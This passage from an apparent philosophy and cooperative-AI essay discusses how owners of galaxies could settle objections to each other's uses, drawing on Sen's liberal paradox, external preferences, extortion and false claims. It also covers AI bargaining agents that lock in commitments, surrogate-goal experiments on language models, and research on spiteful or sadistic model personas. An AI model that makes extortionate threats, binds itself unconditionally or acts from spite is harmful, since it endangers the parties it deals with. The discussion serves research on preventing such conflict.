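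Some parties may refuse to share because half the resources are worth much less than half as much to them as all the resources. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the available matter, a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)² = M²/4, but a 50 percent chance of everything is worth M²/2, so the agent would rather fight at those odds. It would accept a peaceful share only if it got at least 71 percent of the matter, since 0.71² is about 0.5.

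If two evenly matched parties both valued matter in this way, their demands would add up to 142 percent, and no division could satisfy both. But a party whose values are easier to satisfy might accept less. If its score grew with the square root of its share, it would accept 25 percent in place of an even chance of everything. The two demands would then add up to 96 percent, so a division could satisfy both. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which benefits both a company that is indifferent to risk and a customer who fears it. He thinks agents with increasing returns are probably rare.

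Even two such agents don't have to go to war. *Moral Trade* suggests tossing a coin when two people would achieve more by working together on either one's project but cannot agree on which. A coin toss for the whole universe would give each of Tomasik's agents the same chance as an evenly matched war, without the destruction. However, the loser might prefer to fight rather than honour the result.

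Increasing returns can also make a bargain over use more attractive, so a party that would never accept half the universe may readily agree to use all of it more carefully. Suppose the creator, with its 80 galaxies, values what it builds by the square of the number of galaxies it fills, and care still reduces the value by 5 percent. Without a deal it scores 80² = 6,400. If it takes over the objector's 20 galaxies and fills all 100 carefully, it scores 0.95 × 100² = 9,500. That is a gain of 48 percent, compared with 19 percent when its values are linear.

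## Deciding which objections an owner must respect

Parties cannot start bargaining until they know whether the creator needs the objector's consent. Many liberals would answer by comparing a galaxy to a large house. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, holds that you should be free to choose the colour of your walls even if most of the community would prefer them white. An owner could claim the same freedom over its galaxies. But Sen proved that this freedom can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. The comparison is also doubtful because a galaxy's inhabitants, unlike walls, may have feelings.

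### Sen's proof

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the novel at the centre of a London obscenity trial in 1960. Two men, a prude and a lewd man, rank the possible outcomes as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

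The prude would rather endure reading the book himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more than the book. Suppose society lets each man decide about his own reading and also respects any preference the two share.

1. If the choice is between the lewd man reading and nobody reading, only the lewd man's behaviour is at stake. He prefers to read, so society must rank his reading above nobody reading.
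2. If the choice is between nobody reading and the prude reading, only the prude's behaviour is at stake. He prefers not to, so society must rank nobody reading above the prude reading.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so society must rank it higher.

The ranking goes round in a circle, and whichever outcome society picks, it must regard another as better.

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, set out what Sen means by a right. Each person with a right has at least two outcomes that differ only in that person's private affairs. If the person prefers one of them, society must never choose the other while the preferred one is available. Sen shows that even if only two people have one such pair each, no method of turning individual rankings into social choices can respect both people's rights and all unanimous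 preferences for every possible set of rankings.

The same thing can happen to two owners. Suppose an objector and a creator have one galaxy each, and a single machine can populate either. The objector would like both galaxies to stay empty, but if the machine must run, the objector would rather run it in its own galaxy and screen out lives of agony. The creator would also prefer that the objector use the machine, because the people would have better lives, but would rather use it in its own galaxy than leave it idle. These are the prude's and the lewd man's rankings, so they produce the same circle.

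Pattanaik and Xu complain that with only one copy of the book, the example is really about how a planner should allocate a scarce object. People usually exercise rights by each making their own choice. Giving each owner its own machine meets that complaint, and the problem remains:

| | Creator populates its galaxy | Creator leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Objector populates its galaxy | Objector −4, creator 3 | Objector −1, creator 2 |
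| Objector leaves it empty | Objector −3, creator 1 | Objector 0, creator 0 |

The objector gains a point by leaving its galaxy empty, and the creator gains a point by populating its own, whatever the other does. The objector ends up with −3 and the creator with 1, although both would prefer −1 and 2, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

The proof depends on nosy preferences. An objector that cared only about its own galaxy would never want to populate it to keep the creator's empty, so there would be no shared preference to respect. The proof also requires both parties to welcome the same change. In the plainer dispute, the creator wants to fill its galaxy and the objector wants it empty, so they share no preference about it and letting the owner decide involves no contradiction. Sen's theorem therefore gives an objector no argument for a veto. It does not show that freedom is incoherent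 either, since one can avoid the contradiction by giving up the demand to respect every unanimous preference. Sen himself would sometimes give it up when the shared preference is illiberal. He adds, in a passage quoted in Schwartz's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, that no voting rule can finally guarantee freedom and that people must come to respect each other's choices.

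### Trading rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. As Chang explains, the prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to, and both would be better off. The two owners could sign a similar contract. The objector would populate its galaxy with care, and the creator would leave its own empty. The objector's score would rise from −3 to −1, and the creator's from 1 to 2. The political philosopher Brian Barry argues that liberals should want such trades, because liberalism protects people from unwanted interference and does not forbid them to trade what it protects.

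Sen objected that under this proposal the right always gives way, so people's wishes about others prevail over their wishes about themselves. Chang answers that both wishes belong to the same person. If the prude cares more about the lewd man's reading than about his own, it would be paternalistic to stop him from acting on that. Sen also pointed out that the lewd man cannot be sure the prude will read the book. As Chang says, this is a practical problem and does not make the trade undesirable. It is a much bigger problem, however, for owners in distant galaxies.

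Sen finally replies that the lewd man might refuse to sign because he believes in letting people read what they like. Chang takes this to mean that the man doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. Sen insists that both men might still be happier with the trade. Sen and Chang disagree about whether unanimity should be judged by what people choose or by what makes them happy. For dividing galaxies, choice seems the better standard, since an owner that is a government or a church may have no happiness to measure.

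Schwartz thinks the puzzle would not arise if someone owned the book. If the lewd man owned it, he could sell it unread to the prude, who would lock it away. An objector could likewise buy the creator's machine and never switch it on. But, as in the earlier bargains, an objector who has nothing the creator wants could not buy it.

### Rights as limits on action

Robert Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. In Nozick's view, people exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and society can rank only the possibilities that remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes these rights as constraints on what individuals, groups and institutions may do, which exist before any government or social contract. A creator with a right to populate its galaxy does not need anyone to agree that a populated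 galaxy is better than an empty one, and Sen's circle does not form without that ranking.

Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, agrees that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading characterisation of liberty, and argues that a defence Sen published in 1983 fails. An example by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), which Pattanaik and Xu retell, shows what is misleading about it. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. They rank the four combinations like this, with the first person's shirt named first:

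| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | White, white | Blue, blue | White, blue | Blue, white |
| Second person | White, blue | Blue, white | White, white | Blue, blue |

Neither knows what the other wants, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad, which for both is white. But the second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in the colour of the second person's own shirt. By Sen's definition society has violated the second person's right, even though both people dressed as they chose.

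Sen has replied to critics of this kind that liberty is partly about results. When a doctor gives an unconscious patient the treatment the patient would have chosen, the doctor respects the patient's liberty, even though the patient did nothing. This is a fair point, but it shows only that people can have rights over outcomes as well as rights to act. An owner who freely runs its own galaxy does not lose its freedom because it regrets the result.

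Pattanaik and Xu find a different problem with defining rights as lists of permitted actions. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not for being Muslim if the worker has a right to religious freedom. The permitted and forbidden dismissals may differ only in motive. Similarly, a creator's neighbours could refuse to trade with it for as long as it runs simulations. Protecting the creator from such penalties would force the neighbours to deal with someone whose conduct they detest, but without that protection, the right to run simulations may be worth little to a creator that depends on trade. An agreement that grants owners freedom over their galaxies should specify whether it includes this protection.

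Nozick's approach also leaves open which actions owners are entitled to take. Pétron and colleagues, in *Negative externalities and Sen's liberalism theorem*, suggest letting a person decide a matter only if the decision does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This would protect the owners' neighbours, but someone still has to decide which effects count. If a neighbour's distress is enough, anyone who objects strongly enough gets a veto.

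### Leaving some preferences out

If we weigh objectors' distress against the owner's benefit, many mild objections can outweigh a severe harm to a few people. Bernard Williams gave a famous example, which Chang discusses. Suppose a prejudiced majority finds the presence of a minority disagreeable, and removing the minority would make each of its 1,000 members 1,000 points worse off and each member of the majority one point better off. A utilitarian who counts every preference must favour removal once the majority exceeds a million. R. M. Hare called such cases fantastic and said that no actual Nazi's desires were strong enough to outweigh the suffering of the victims. Chang replies that the desires need not be strong if enough people have them. In a universe settled on a large scale, an owner with unpopular tastes could easily have a million or even a trillion neighbours.

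Ronald Dworkin would count only people's personal preferences and ignore all their external ones. He argued that including both is a form of double counting, because a person's prospects would then depend both on what others wanted for themselves and on how much they liked or respected that person. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove. Dworkin later said that the phrase "double counting" only summarised his argument.

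The argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but Dworkin thinks a utilitarian cannot be neutral about this one, because it rejects the principle of equal weight. Chang finds no strict contradiction, since one can believe that a theory is false and still count the satisfaction of those who believe it. But a utilitarian who did this would be adopting policies because people believed in them, not because they were right. Barry likewise thinks it would be eccentric for a utilitarian to count Barry's own judgment as part of a judgment about social welfare.

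This last point applies to suffering-focused objectors. They are making a moral claim, that creating miserable people is wrong, rather than stating a preference for empty galaxies. A judge should assess that claim on its merits, regardless of how many people make it or how upset they are.

The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower exclusion. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping that person to hurt another. He still counted altruistic preferences, such as special concern for one's family, but later accepted Dworkin's broader exclusion. Most suffering-focused objectors act from sympathy, so only the broader exclusion would rule out their objections.

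Dworkin's rule also goes too far by ignoring even a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that if a planner ignored what environmentalists gain from recycling, the planner would count only their effort and should try to make them stop. By the same reasoning, a planner would regard a suffering-focused owner's empty half as a waste and put it to use. Chang's version counts moral beliefs about how to live one's own life and excludes them only when people try to impose them on others. The owner may then keep its half empty for moral reasons, but it can't object on those grounds to how the other half is used.

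Chang combines this with Gibbard's proposal in a theory he calls liberal consequentialism. External preferences count if satisfying them would make everyone better off, but not if someone would have to make a sacrifice. Suppose a thousand owners want a neighbour to end its simulations and offer it compensation. Their wishes count if the neighbour would end up a penny better off, but not if it would end up a penny worse off. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think it odd that such a small difference should change the whole basis of a decision. Chang answers that only the second case makes someone worse off to satisfy other people's preferences about how to live. In practice the thousand owners could add two pennies to their offer, so the main effect of Chang's rule is that they have to pay the neighbour.

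Graham (2000), in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, doubts that anyone can draw such a line cleanly. He argues that rights and intentions are not enough to explain why nosy preferences should not count, so one must also appeal to the consequences of acting on them. But any other preference will share some of the features that make nosy ones objectionable. An owner who wants a thousand galaxies for itself deprives others of them, and may do more harm than a busybody who dislikes their art. Chang would answer that the first owner's preference hurts others only incidentally, while the busybody's is about them. That difference is real, but it does not show that the busybody does more harm. Graham's argument should make a judge wary of dismissing an objection just because it is nosy.

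The table compares these rules with the further option of ignoring the objector's feelings and counting objections from anyone the owner's conduct directly affects.

| Objection | Dworkin | Harsanyi's earlier view | Counting those directly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your simulations are ugly" | Ignored | Counted, unless it comes from ill will | Nobody to count |
| "You have more galaxies than I do" | Ignored | Ignored if it comes from envy | Only a claim to the galaxies themselves would count |
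| "The people you create are suffering" | Ignored | Counted | The people count, but the objector's distress does not |
| "You are leaving your galaxy empty" | Ignored | Counted | Nobody to count, unless possible people matter |

### When the owner creates victims

An abolitionist who objected to a neighbour's slaves also had an external preference. It would be reasonable to ignore the abolitionist's distress, but only if one counted the slaves' wishes about their own lives, which are as personal as any. Dworkin's principle of equal concern requires counting them. If created minds matter morally, their wishes must be counted too, and someone who objects on their behalf is reporting a harm to them more than expressing a personal dislike. The case against an owner who creates ten million people in agony is equally strong whether a million neighbours object or nobody has noticed.

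This limits what every earlier theory allows an owner to do. Sen's condition covers only a person's private affairs, which do not include the lives of ten million other people. The contracts Gibbard recommends can waive only the signers' rights, so two owners cannot sign away the rights of the inhabitants. Nozick's constraints protect individuals from any person or group, presumably including whoever owns the galaxy they live in. Even minds that cannot act could have rights of this sort. Pattanaik and Xu distinguish active rights, such as the right to criticise a government, from passive rights, such as the right not to be arrested without a warrant, which protect people whether or not they act.

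#### Whether the created beings matter

If a simulated wolf feels nothing, letting it go hungry wrongs nobody, and a neighbour who still objects is in the same position as the majority that wants white walls. But the parties may disagree about whether it feels anything, and have no agreed test. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a trillion simulated animals can suffer. A judge who multiplies the probability by the number of animals will treat this as seriously as 100 billion animals that certainly can. However, the same method would give some protection to almost any large enough computation, because we can rarely be certain that nothing in it feels. A reasonable compromise is to require precautions that burden the owner little, such as leaving out scenes of torture, and to demand better evidence before requiring anything more.

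#### Whether their lives are good overall

On nearly every moral view, people whose lives are nothing but agony have a complaint against whoever knowingly created them. People who are glad to be alive despite some terrible days are less clearly victims, because their only alternative was never to exist. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Suppose a creator populates a galaxy with little planning when it could have planned carefully. Careful planning would have produced different people, so if the existing people have lives worth living, they cannot claim that it would have made them better off.

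The difficulty largely disappears once people exist. If an owner withholds pain relief from an inhabitant, that same person would have been better off with it. An objector therefore has a stronger case for setting a standard for how inhabitants are treated than for banning their creation. The owner may be free to decide whether anyone lives in its galaxy but still have no right to neglect the people who do.

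#### Whether creating them can wrong them

Some philosophers think that creating anyone is wrong in itself, because every life includes serious harms and nobody can consent to being born. If they are right, the suffering-focused owner has a valid complaint on behalf of the people in even the happiest galaxy. But the argument applies equally to parents on Earth, and few people would let a neighbour forbid them to have children.

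A galaxy whose inhabitants are mostly happy is a harder case. Suppose it has a trillion inhabitants, each of whom had a one-in-a-million chance of a life worse than nothing. About a million of them will then have such lives. Ordinary parents take a similar and probably larger risk when they have a child, and most people think this acceptable if the parents take reasonable care. Someone who judges the owner by the risk to each person should therefore allow the galaxy. But someone who counts the victims will see a million ruined lives, too many for the happiness of others to excuse.

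Neither way of judging is obviously mistaken, but the first has to allow any number of miserable lives as long as enough happy ones accompany them, and the second, if it forbids ever creating a life of agony, rules out having children. A judge could require the owner to screen out bad lives wherever it can do so with moderate resources, and to help or compensate anyone the screening misses. That would meet the claims that are easiest to defend, but it would not satisfy an objector who thinks one life of torment outweighs any number of good ones. Whether that objector is right is an ethical question that no theory of ownership can settle.

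### Whether an empty galaxy wrongs anyone

When the pro-creation owner complains about its neighbour's empty galaxy, one should again set aside the objector's disappointment and ask who the victim is. Existing people who need somewhere to live may well have a claim to the galaxy, but that is an ordinary dispute about who should own it. Otherwise, the only possible victims are the people who would have lived there, and they do not exist.

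A possible person's claim to be created would have to be what Pattanaik and Xu call a positive right, which obliges others to act and not just to refrain from acting. A child's right to free schooling is an example. But that child exists and can object even if the government builds no school, whereas nobody would hold a right to be created unless someone had already honoured it. Leaving a galaxy empty is therefore better described as missing a chance to do good than as harming someone.

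Someone with pro-creation values can accept this description but deny that it settles anything, because an act can be bad without wronging anyone. A total utilitarian thinks that failing to create a trillion happy lives is as bad as destroying an equal amount of happiness. Defenders of the asymmetry reply that only people who come to exist can have a complaint.

That reply is convincing as an account of what owners owe to others, but much weaker as an account of which universe is best. A judge who wants to maximise value and accepts total utilitarianism should regard both objections as equally serious and might have to overrule the owner of the empty galaxy. Most people would recoil from the small-scale equivalent, forcing a couple to have a child because the child would be happy. A judge could consistently uphold the neighbour's right to leave its galaxy empty and still think that doing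 so was a great pity.

### Why the loser may still fight

A ruling against an objector decides who is entitled to do what, but the objector minds the neighbour's conduct as much as before. Suppose a creator's galaxies make an objector 80 points worse off, and the objector could start a war that would lose it 10 points and have a 30 percent chance of emptying them. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 80 − 10 = 14 points to the objector, and it is still worth 14 points after a judge rules that the objection carries no weight.

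The ruling can keep the peace if it changes what the objector expects to gain from fighting. If other owners promise to defend the creator, and this cuts the objector's chance of success to 10 percent, fighting is worth 8 − 10 = −2 points and the objector does better not to fight. An objector who accepts the judge's authority might also give way without any threat of force. Sen thought freedom ultimately depends on this kind of respect for others' choices. People are probably less likely to show such respect when they believe the ruling has abandoned victims than when they have only lost an argument about taste.

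A creator whose rights nobody disputes may therefore still have a reason to compromise. In the earlier bargain, the creator gave up 4 points by filling 80 galaxies with care, which cut the objector's loss from 80 points to 8. After that compromise, the objector would expect to lose 7.6 points by fighting, even with a 30 percent chance of winning. The creator might think avoiding a fight is worth 4 points, but if it compromises only because the objector is willing to fight, other parties have a reason to appear willing too.

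## Guarding the bargain against threats and false claims

A party that cares only about its own galaxies can protect itself by defending their borders. Oesterheld's imaginary Namuhs are indifferent to what happens elsewhere, so nobody can hurt them without attacking them. Border defences protect a party with nosy preferences much less, because anyone with resources can produce what that party objects to in their own territory and demand concessions to stop. Suffering-focused parties are especially vulnerable to this. Someone who only wants as many happy people as possible is harder to extort, since the worst a rival can do with its own galaxies is leave them empty.

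Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animal mistreatment, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

### Telling threats from ordinary uses

An objector might think the same of a neighbour who has never threatened anyone. In the earlier example, the creator fills its 80 galaxies plainly and the objector leaves its 20 empty. The objector would be 80 points better off if the creator did not exist, but the creator is only pursuing its own goals. A better test for a threat is whether the other party would do the same thing if it could not win a concession by doing so. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues,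 2026) similarly describes threats as harmful actions that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in".

By this test, the creator's ordinary use is not a threat, because it would fill its galaxies the same way even if the objector had nothing to give. Now suppose the creator demands all 20 of the objector's galaxies. If the objector refuses, the creator will put 5 of its own galaxies to a use worth 0 to itself and −10 per galaxy to the objector.

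| Outcome | Creator's score | Objector's score |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 80 | −80 |
| The objector surrenders 20 galaxies, and the creator fills them plainly | 100 | −100 |
| The objector refuses, and the creator carries out the threat | 75 | −125 |
| The earlier bargain: the creator fills all 100 galaxies carefully | 95 | −10 |

If the creator carried out its threat, it would lose 5 points and the objector would lose 45. The objector loses only 20 by giving in, so if it believes the threat, it will surrender everything. It then has nothing left to trade for care, and the creator, which now scores 100, has no reason to return to a bargain that would give it 95.

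The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a party would have done in other circumstances. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann finds it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trades. Suppose the creator dislikes misery and would have filled its galaxies carefully anyway, but says it will fill them plainly unless the objector compensates it. This is a threat, but a creator that really preferred plain use could make the same offer in the same words without threatening anyone.

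The test also does not settle which conduct is permissible. In the earlier war example, the objector expected to gain 14 points by attacking, even if nobody offered it anything, so its warning that it would attack was not a threat in this sense. Once other owners promised to defend the creator, the objector would have expected to lose by attacking, and the same warning would have been a threat. A judge could reasonably forbid the attack in both cases.

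An objector might adopt a policy of refusing to give in to threats. The creator stands to gain 20 points or lose 5, so threatening loses it points on average if the objector gives in less than one time in five. A party known to refuse should therefore attract few threats. But Baumann warns that threateners may punish anyone who adopts such a policy, to discourage others, and that the punishment would harm what the party really cares about. He does not consider this a decisive objection. The policy also leaves the objector at −125 if the creator has already bound itself to act.

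### Objections invented for payment

Objectors can abuse a bargain too, by exaggerating an objection or adopting a new one to be compensated for dropping it. Suppose that, in the consensium example, one of the million owners likes consensium as much as everyone else but claims to lose a point for every galaxy of it. The others would compensate this owner with about 500,000 galaxies for its own simulations. Its true score would then be about 500,000, while each of the others' scores would fall from 1,000 to about 500.

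Other owners would notice, and if 999 of them made the same false claim, each would receive about 1,000 galaxies, leaving only about 1,000 for consensium. Each honest owner would then score about 1, the same as if nobody had cooperated. Dishonesty by a tenth of one percent of the owners would therefore use up the entire benefit of cooperation. Detecting lies would not fully solve the problem, because a party that can rewrite its own values could adopt the objection sincerely.

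Past conduct offers some protection against false claims. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn about an agent's values largely from what it does. An agent that often acts to avoid death, for example, probably cares about survival. An owner's objection to suffering is believable if it spent heavily on preventing suffering long before anyone offered to pay. But an owner that expects negotiations can start building such a record in advance.

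Claimants have less reason to fake an objection when the concession offered is one that only a real objector would value. Instead of handing over galaxies, the others could offer to change the consensium or produce less of it, which would give a pretender nothing it wanted. Similarly, in the bargain with the creator, the objector asks for care, which would be worthless to someone who only pretended to mind. This check fails if claimants can sell the concession back, and it gives less to honest objectors who would have preferred galaxies.

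The parties can also fix a baseline before they start bargaining. They might count only the objections each had registered, and the uses each had begun or planned, by a date when nobody expected payment. This also helps against threats, because if a judge measures the creator's gains from the 80 points of its ordinary use, announcing a worse use does not improve its bargaining position. However, a fixed baseline ignores anyone whose values honestly change later.

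### What carried-out threats could destroy

Suppose parties spend 99 percent of all resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the world achieves 98 percent of its possible value. If it does 50 times as much harm, that falls to 49 percent, and at 99 times it falls to zero.

The harm could be this serious under the moral views discussed earlier that give bad things extra weight or put no limit on how much they count. Forethought adds that some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good things that would make up for them. If threats consumed a large share of resources, even people who weigh good and bad equally would see most of the value lost.

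Threats can do damage even if nobody ever carries one out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. It also cautions that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats might not be both stable and acceptable to all sides. It concludes that preventing threats deserves great effort, even if it requires considerable sacrifices.

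The argument depends on what share of resources would go to carrying out threats, which Forethought does not estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They add that little public writing about it exists, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely. There is some reason to hope the share would be small, because a party that has to carry out a threat has already failed to get what it wanted and loses something by carrying it out, as the creator would lose 5 points. The damage therefore depends heavily on how often parties misjudge one another.

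### Commitments that collide

Parties that can make firm commitments may misjudge one another more often. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before noticing the conflict. Promising to back down if the demands conflict may not help, because the promise gives the other system a reason to demand more. Each may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally.

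DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides bargaining between two AI systems into two phases. In the first, each system decides what to commit to, what to learn about the other's commitments, and how to prepare. In the second, they exchange demands and state what each will do if the demands conflict. A system's commitments can depend on the other's. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. It might also refuse to learn the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first, but this is risky because both systems may refuse.

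The model allows the systems to mispredict each other, but it assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two systems interact at a time. DiGiovanni expects the first two simplifications to matter little for the most promising remedies. They seem to matter more for nosy preferences, because the strength of an objection is private information. With more than two parties, a creator might carry out a threat against one neighbour to impress the rest.

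Parties that sincerely want to be fair can also come into conflict. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied learning systems that follow different ideas of fairness, such as maximizing the total score or getting the best result for whoever does worst. The systems often failed to cooperate when these principles led to different outcomes, as Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's do for the creator and the objector. Systems that could switch between principles cooperated significantly more, but more accommodating systems are also easier to exploit.

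### Giving threats a harmless target

Since nobody can prevent every threat, some researchers look for ways to make carried-out threats less harmful. One idea is for a party to adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to draw threats away from what the party originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a web page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works on preventing astronomical suffering. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If an extortionist then threatens to make the sphere, and does so when Alice refuses his demands, the result is a harmless object.

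The objector could try something similar by giving the AI system that bargains for it a strong aversion to some kind of mindless computation, at −10 points per galaxy. The creator could then threaten to run that computation in 5 galaxies. The AI would score this outcome at −125, the same as the original threat. The outcome scores −75 by the objector's original values, slightly better than if the creator had made no threat, because 5 fewer galaxies contain suffering. But a surrogate goal does not stop extortion, because the AI has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it believed the threat, it would still surrender the 20 galaxies, leaving the objector at −100.

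The creator must also believe that the AI has the new aversion, but the AI should not waste resources on it when nobody is making threats. Baumann points out that these requirements conflict, since an agent that never acts on a goal gives others little reason to believe it has that goal. Building AI systems with goals that everyone can inspect might resolve the conflict. The new target should also be about as attractive to threateners as the old one. If it is less attractive, they will ignore it, and if more, it encourages extortion. Private information about costs makes this balance hard to strike.

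Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several parties share an objection. A threat to create suffering puts pressure on every suffering-focused party, whereas a threat against one party's surrogate goal affects only that party. A threatener may therefore prefer to threaten suffering. The parties could adopt the same surrogate goal, but each might be better off choosing a different one to escape threats aimed at the group.

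Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat surrogate threats like real ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing a normal threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. For example, someone who might spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business could threaten to burn the $100 instead. The goal was for the models to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

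Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One trained the model further on suitable responses. The other used three separate prompts: one to detect a surrogate threat, one to rewrite it as the corresponding normal threat, and one to ask for a response without mentioning surrogate goals. The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its prompt indicates that nobody will get hurt. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In situations without threats, it changed the models' responses by at most about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models.

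These results show that a model can respond to surrogate threats in roughly the right way, but they come from older systems, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. The experiments did not test whether a threatener would choose the harmless target, which is just as important.

### Making conflict cheaper

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off regardless of their original strategies. In another kind, simulated war, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and honour the result. DiGiovanni considers such methods unusually robust because the parties need not agree on what is fair.

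They do not have to agree on who would win, either. In the earlier example, two owners each believed they had a 60 percent chance of winning a war over 100 galaxies, so no division could satisfy both. Each expected to score 20 − 5 = 15 from a real war. A simulated war avoids the loss of 5, so it is worth 20 to each and both should prefer it. They would need a simulation that both trusted and a way to make the loser comply. A suffering-focused owner would also insist that the simulated soldiers feel nothing.

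It is less clear that each party would choose to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study computer programs that read one another's code before acting. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

| Time | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
|---|---|---|
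| First slot | 3 | 1 |
| Second slot | 1 | 3 |
| Third slot | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, both people get 0. Programs that can renegotiate would detect the clash and switch to the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, parties lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets the least it could get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The proof assumes that the parties can read each other's programs exactly, commit independently, and do not expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

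Protection against conflict may also encourage parties to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni therefore suggests checking whether a party makes the same demands as it would if the other refused to take part. A stricter check is whether it would have made the same demands if it had known in advance that the other would refuse. Suppose a party demands 60 percent whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other would refuse. It passes the first check but fails the second. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question which check the parties need.

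#### Selling the risk of a clash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, bring in outsiders who bet on the outcome. In one of their games, two players each choose to dare or swerve. Their scores add up to 6 unless both dare, in which case each scores −9 and the total is −18. The scheme has four steps:

1. The players agree to treat their choices as tokens. Whatever they choose, they will actually carry out an outcome worth 6 in total.
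2. They promise to make payments that give each of them the score its choice would normally have produced. If both dare, they must pay out 24 points to end up with −9 each.
3. They sell the right to that payment to an outsider and split the price.
4. They make their choices and settle up.

If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, both will dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. The sale raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6. The players must not commit to strategies before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a clash more likely. The scheme also assumes that payments transfer value without loss and that the buyer cannot influence the game. A universe divided among a few great powers might have no suitable outsider, though two separate groups of players could swap such rights instead.

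Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with a willing buyer, the method can help essentially whenever the players' scores do not always add up to the same total. If a creator and an objector can only fill galaxies plainly or leave them empty, their scores always sum to zero, so the method cannot help. Carrying out the creator's threat, however, would lower their combined score from 0 to −50, and a safe Pareto improvement could avoid that loss.

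Parties could more simply promise not to take certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study such promises when observers can detect a breach afterwards. Owners might promise never to use a galaxy in a way that has no value to them and that a neighbour would hate.

### When a party wants others to suffer

The creator in these examples has been indifferent to the objector's losses, but a spiteful creator would enjoy them. If it switches a plainly filled galaxy to the hated use, it loses 1 point and the objector loses a further 9. It will do this without expecting any concession if it values each point the objector loses at more than one-ninth of a point. Under the test, the act then counts as an ordinary use, though an especially nasty one. Harsanyi would give no weight to a malicious preference, but that would not stop the creator from acting on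 it.

Milder spite makes threats more believable. If the creator values each of the objector's lost points at 0.1, it loses only 0.5 points instead of 5 by carrying out the threat in all 5 galaxies. A surrogate goal may not help, because a party that wants real suffering has little interest in a harmless substitute.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research programme on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models. It treats these traits as parts of a persona, a set of traits that tend to occur together, and uses personas to study how a model's tendencies carry over to unfamiliar situations. Intervening on personas can help only if the traits do occur together and developers can change them before the systems gain power. Developers cannot change a spiteful party that evolved or that somebody else designed, so its neighbours would have to rely on defence and deterrence.

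### Whether competition favours indifference to suffering

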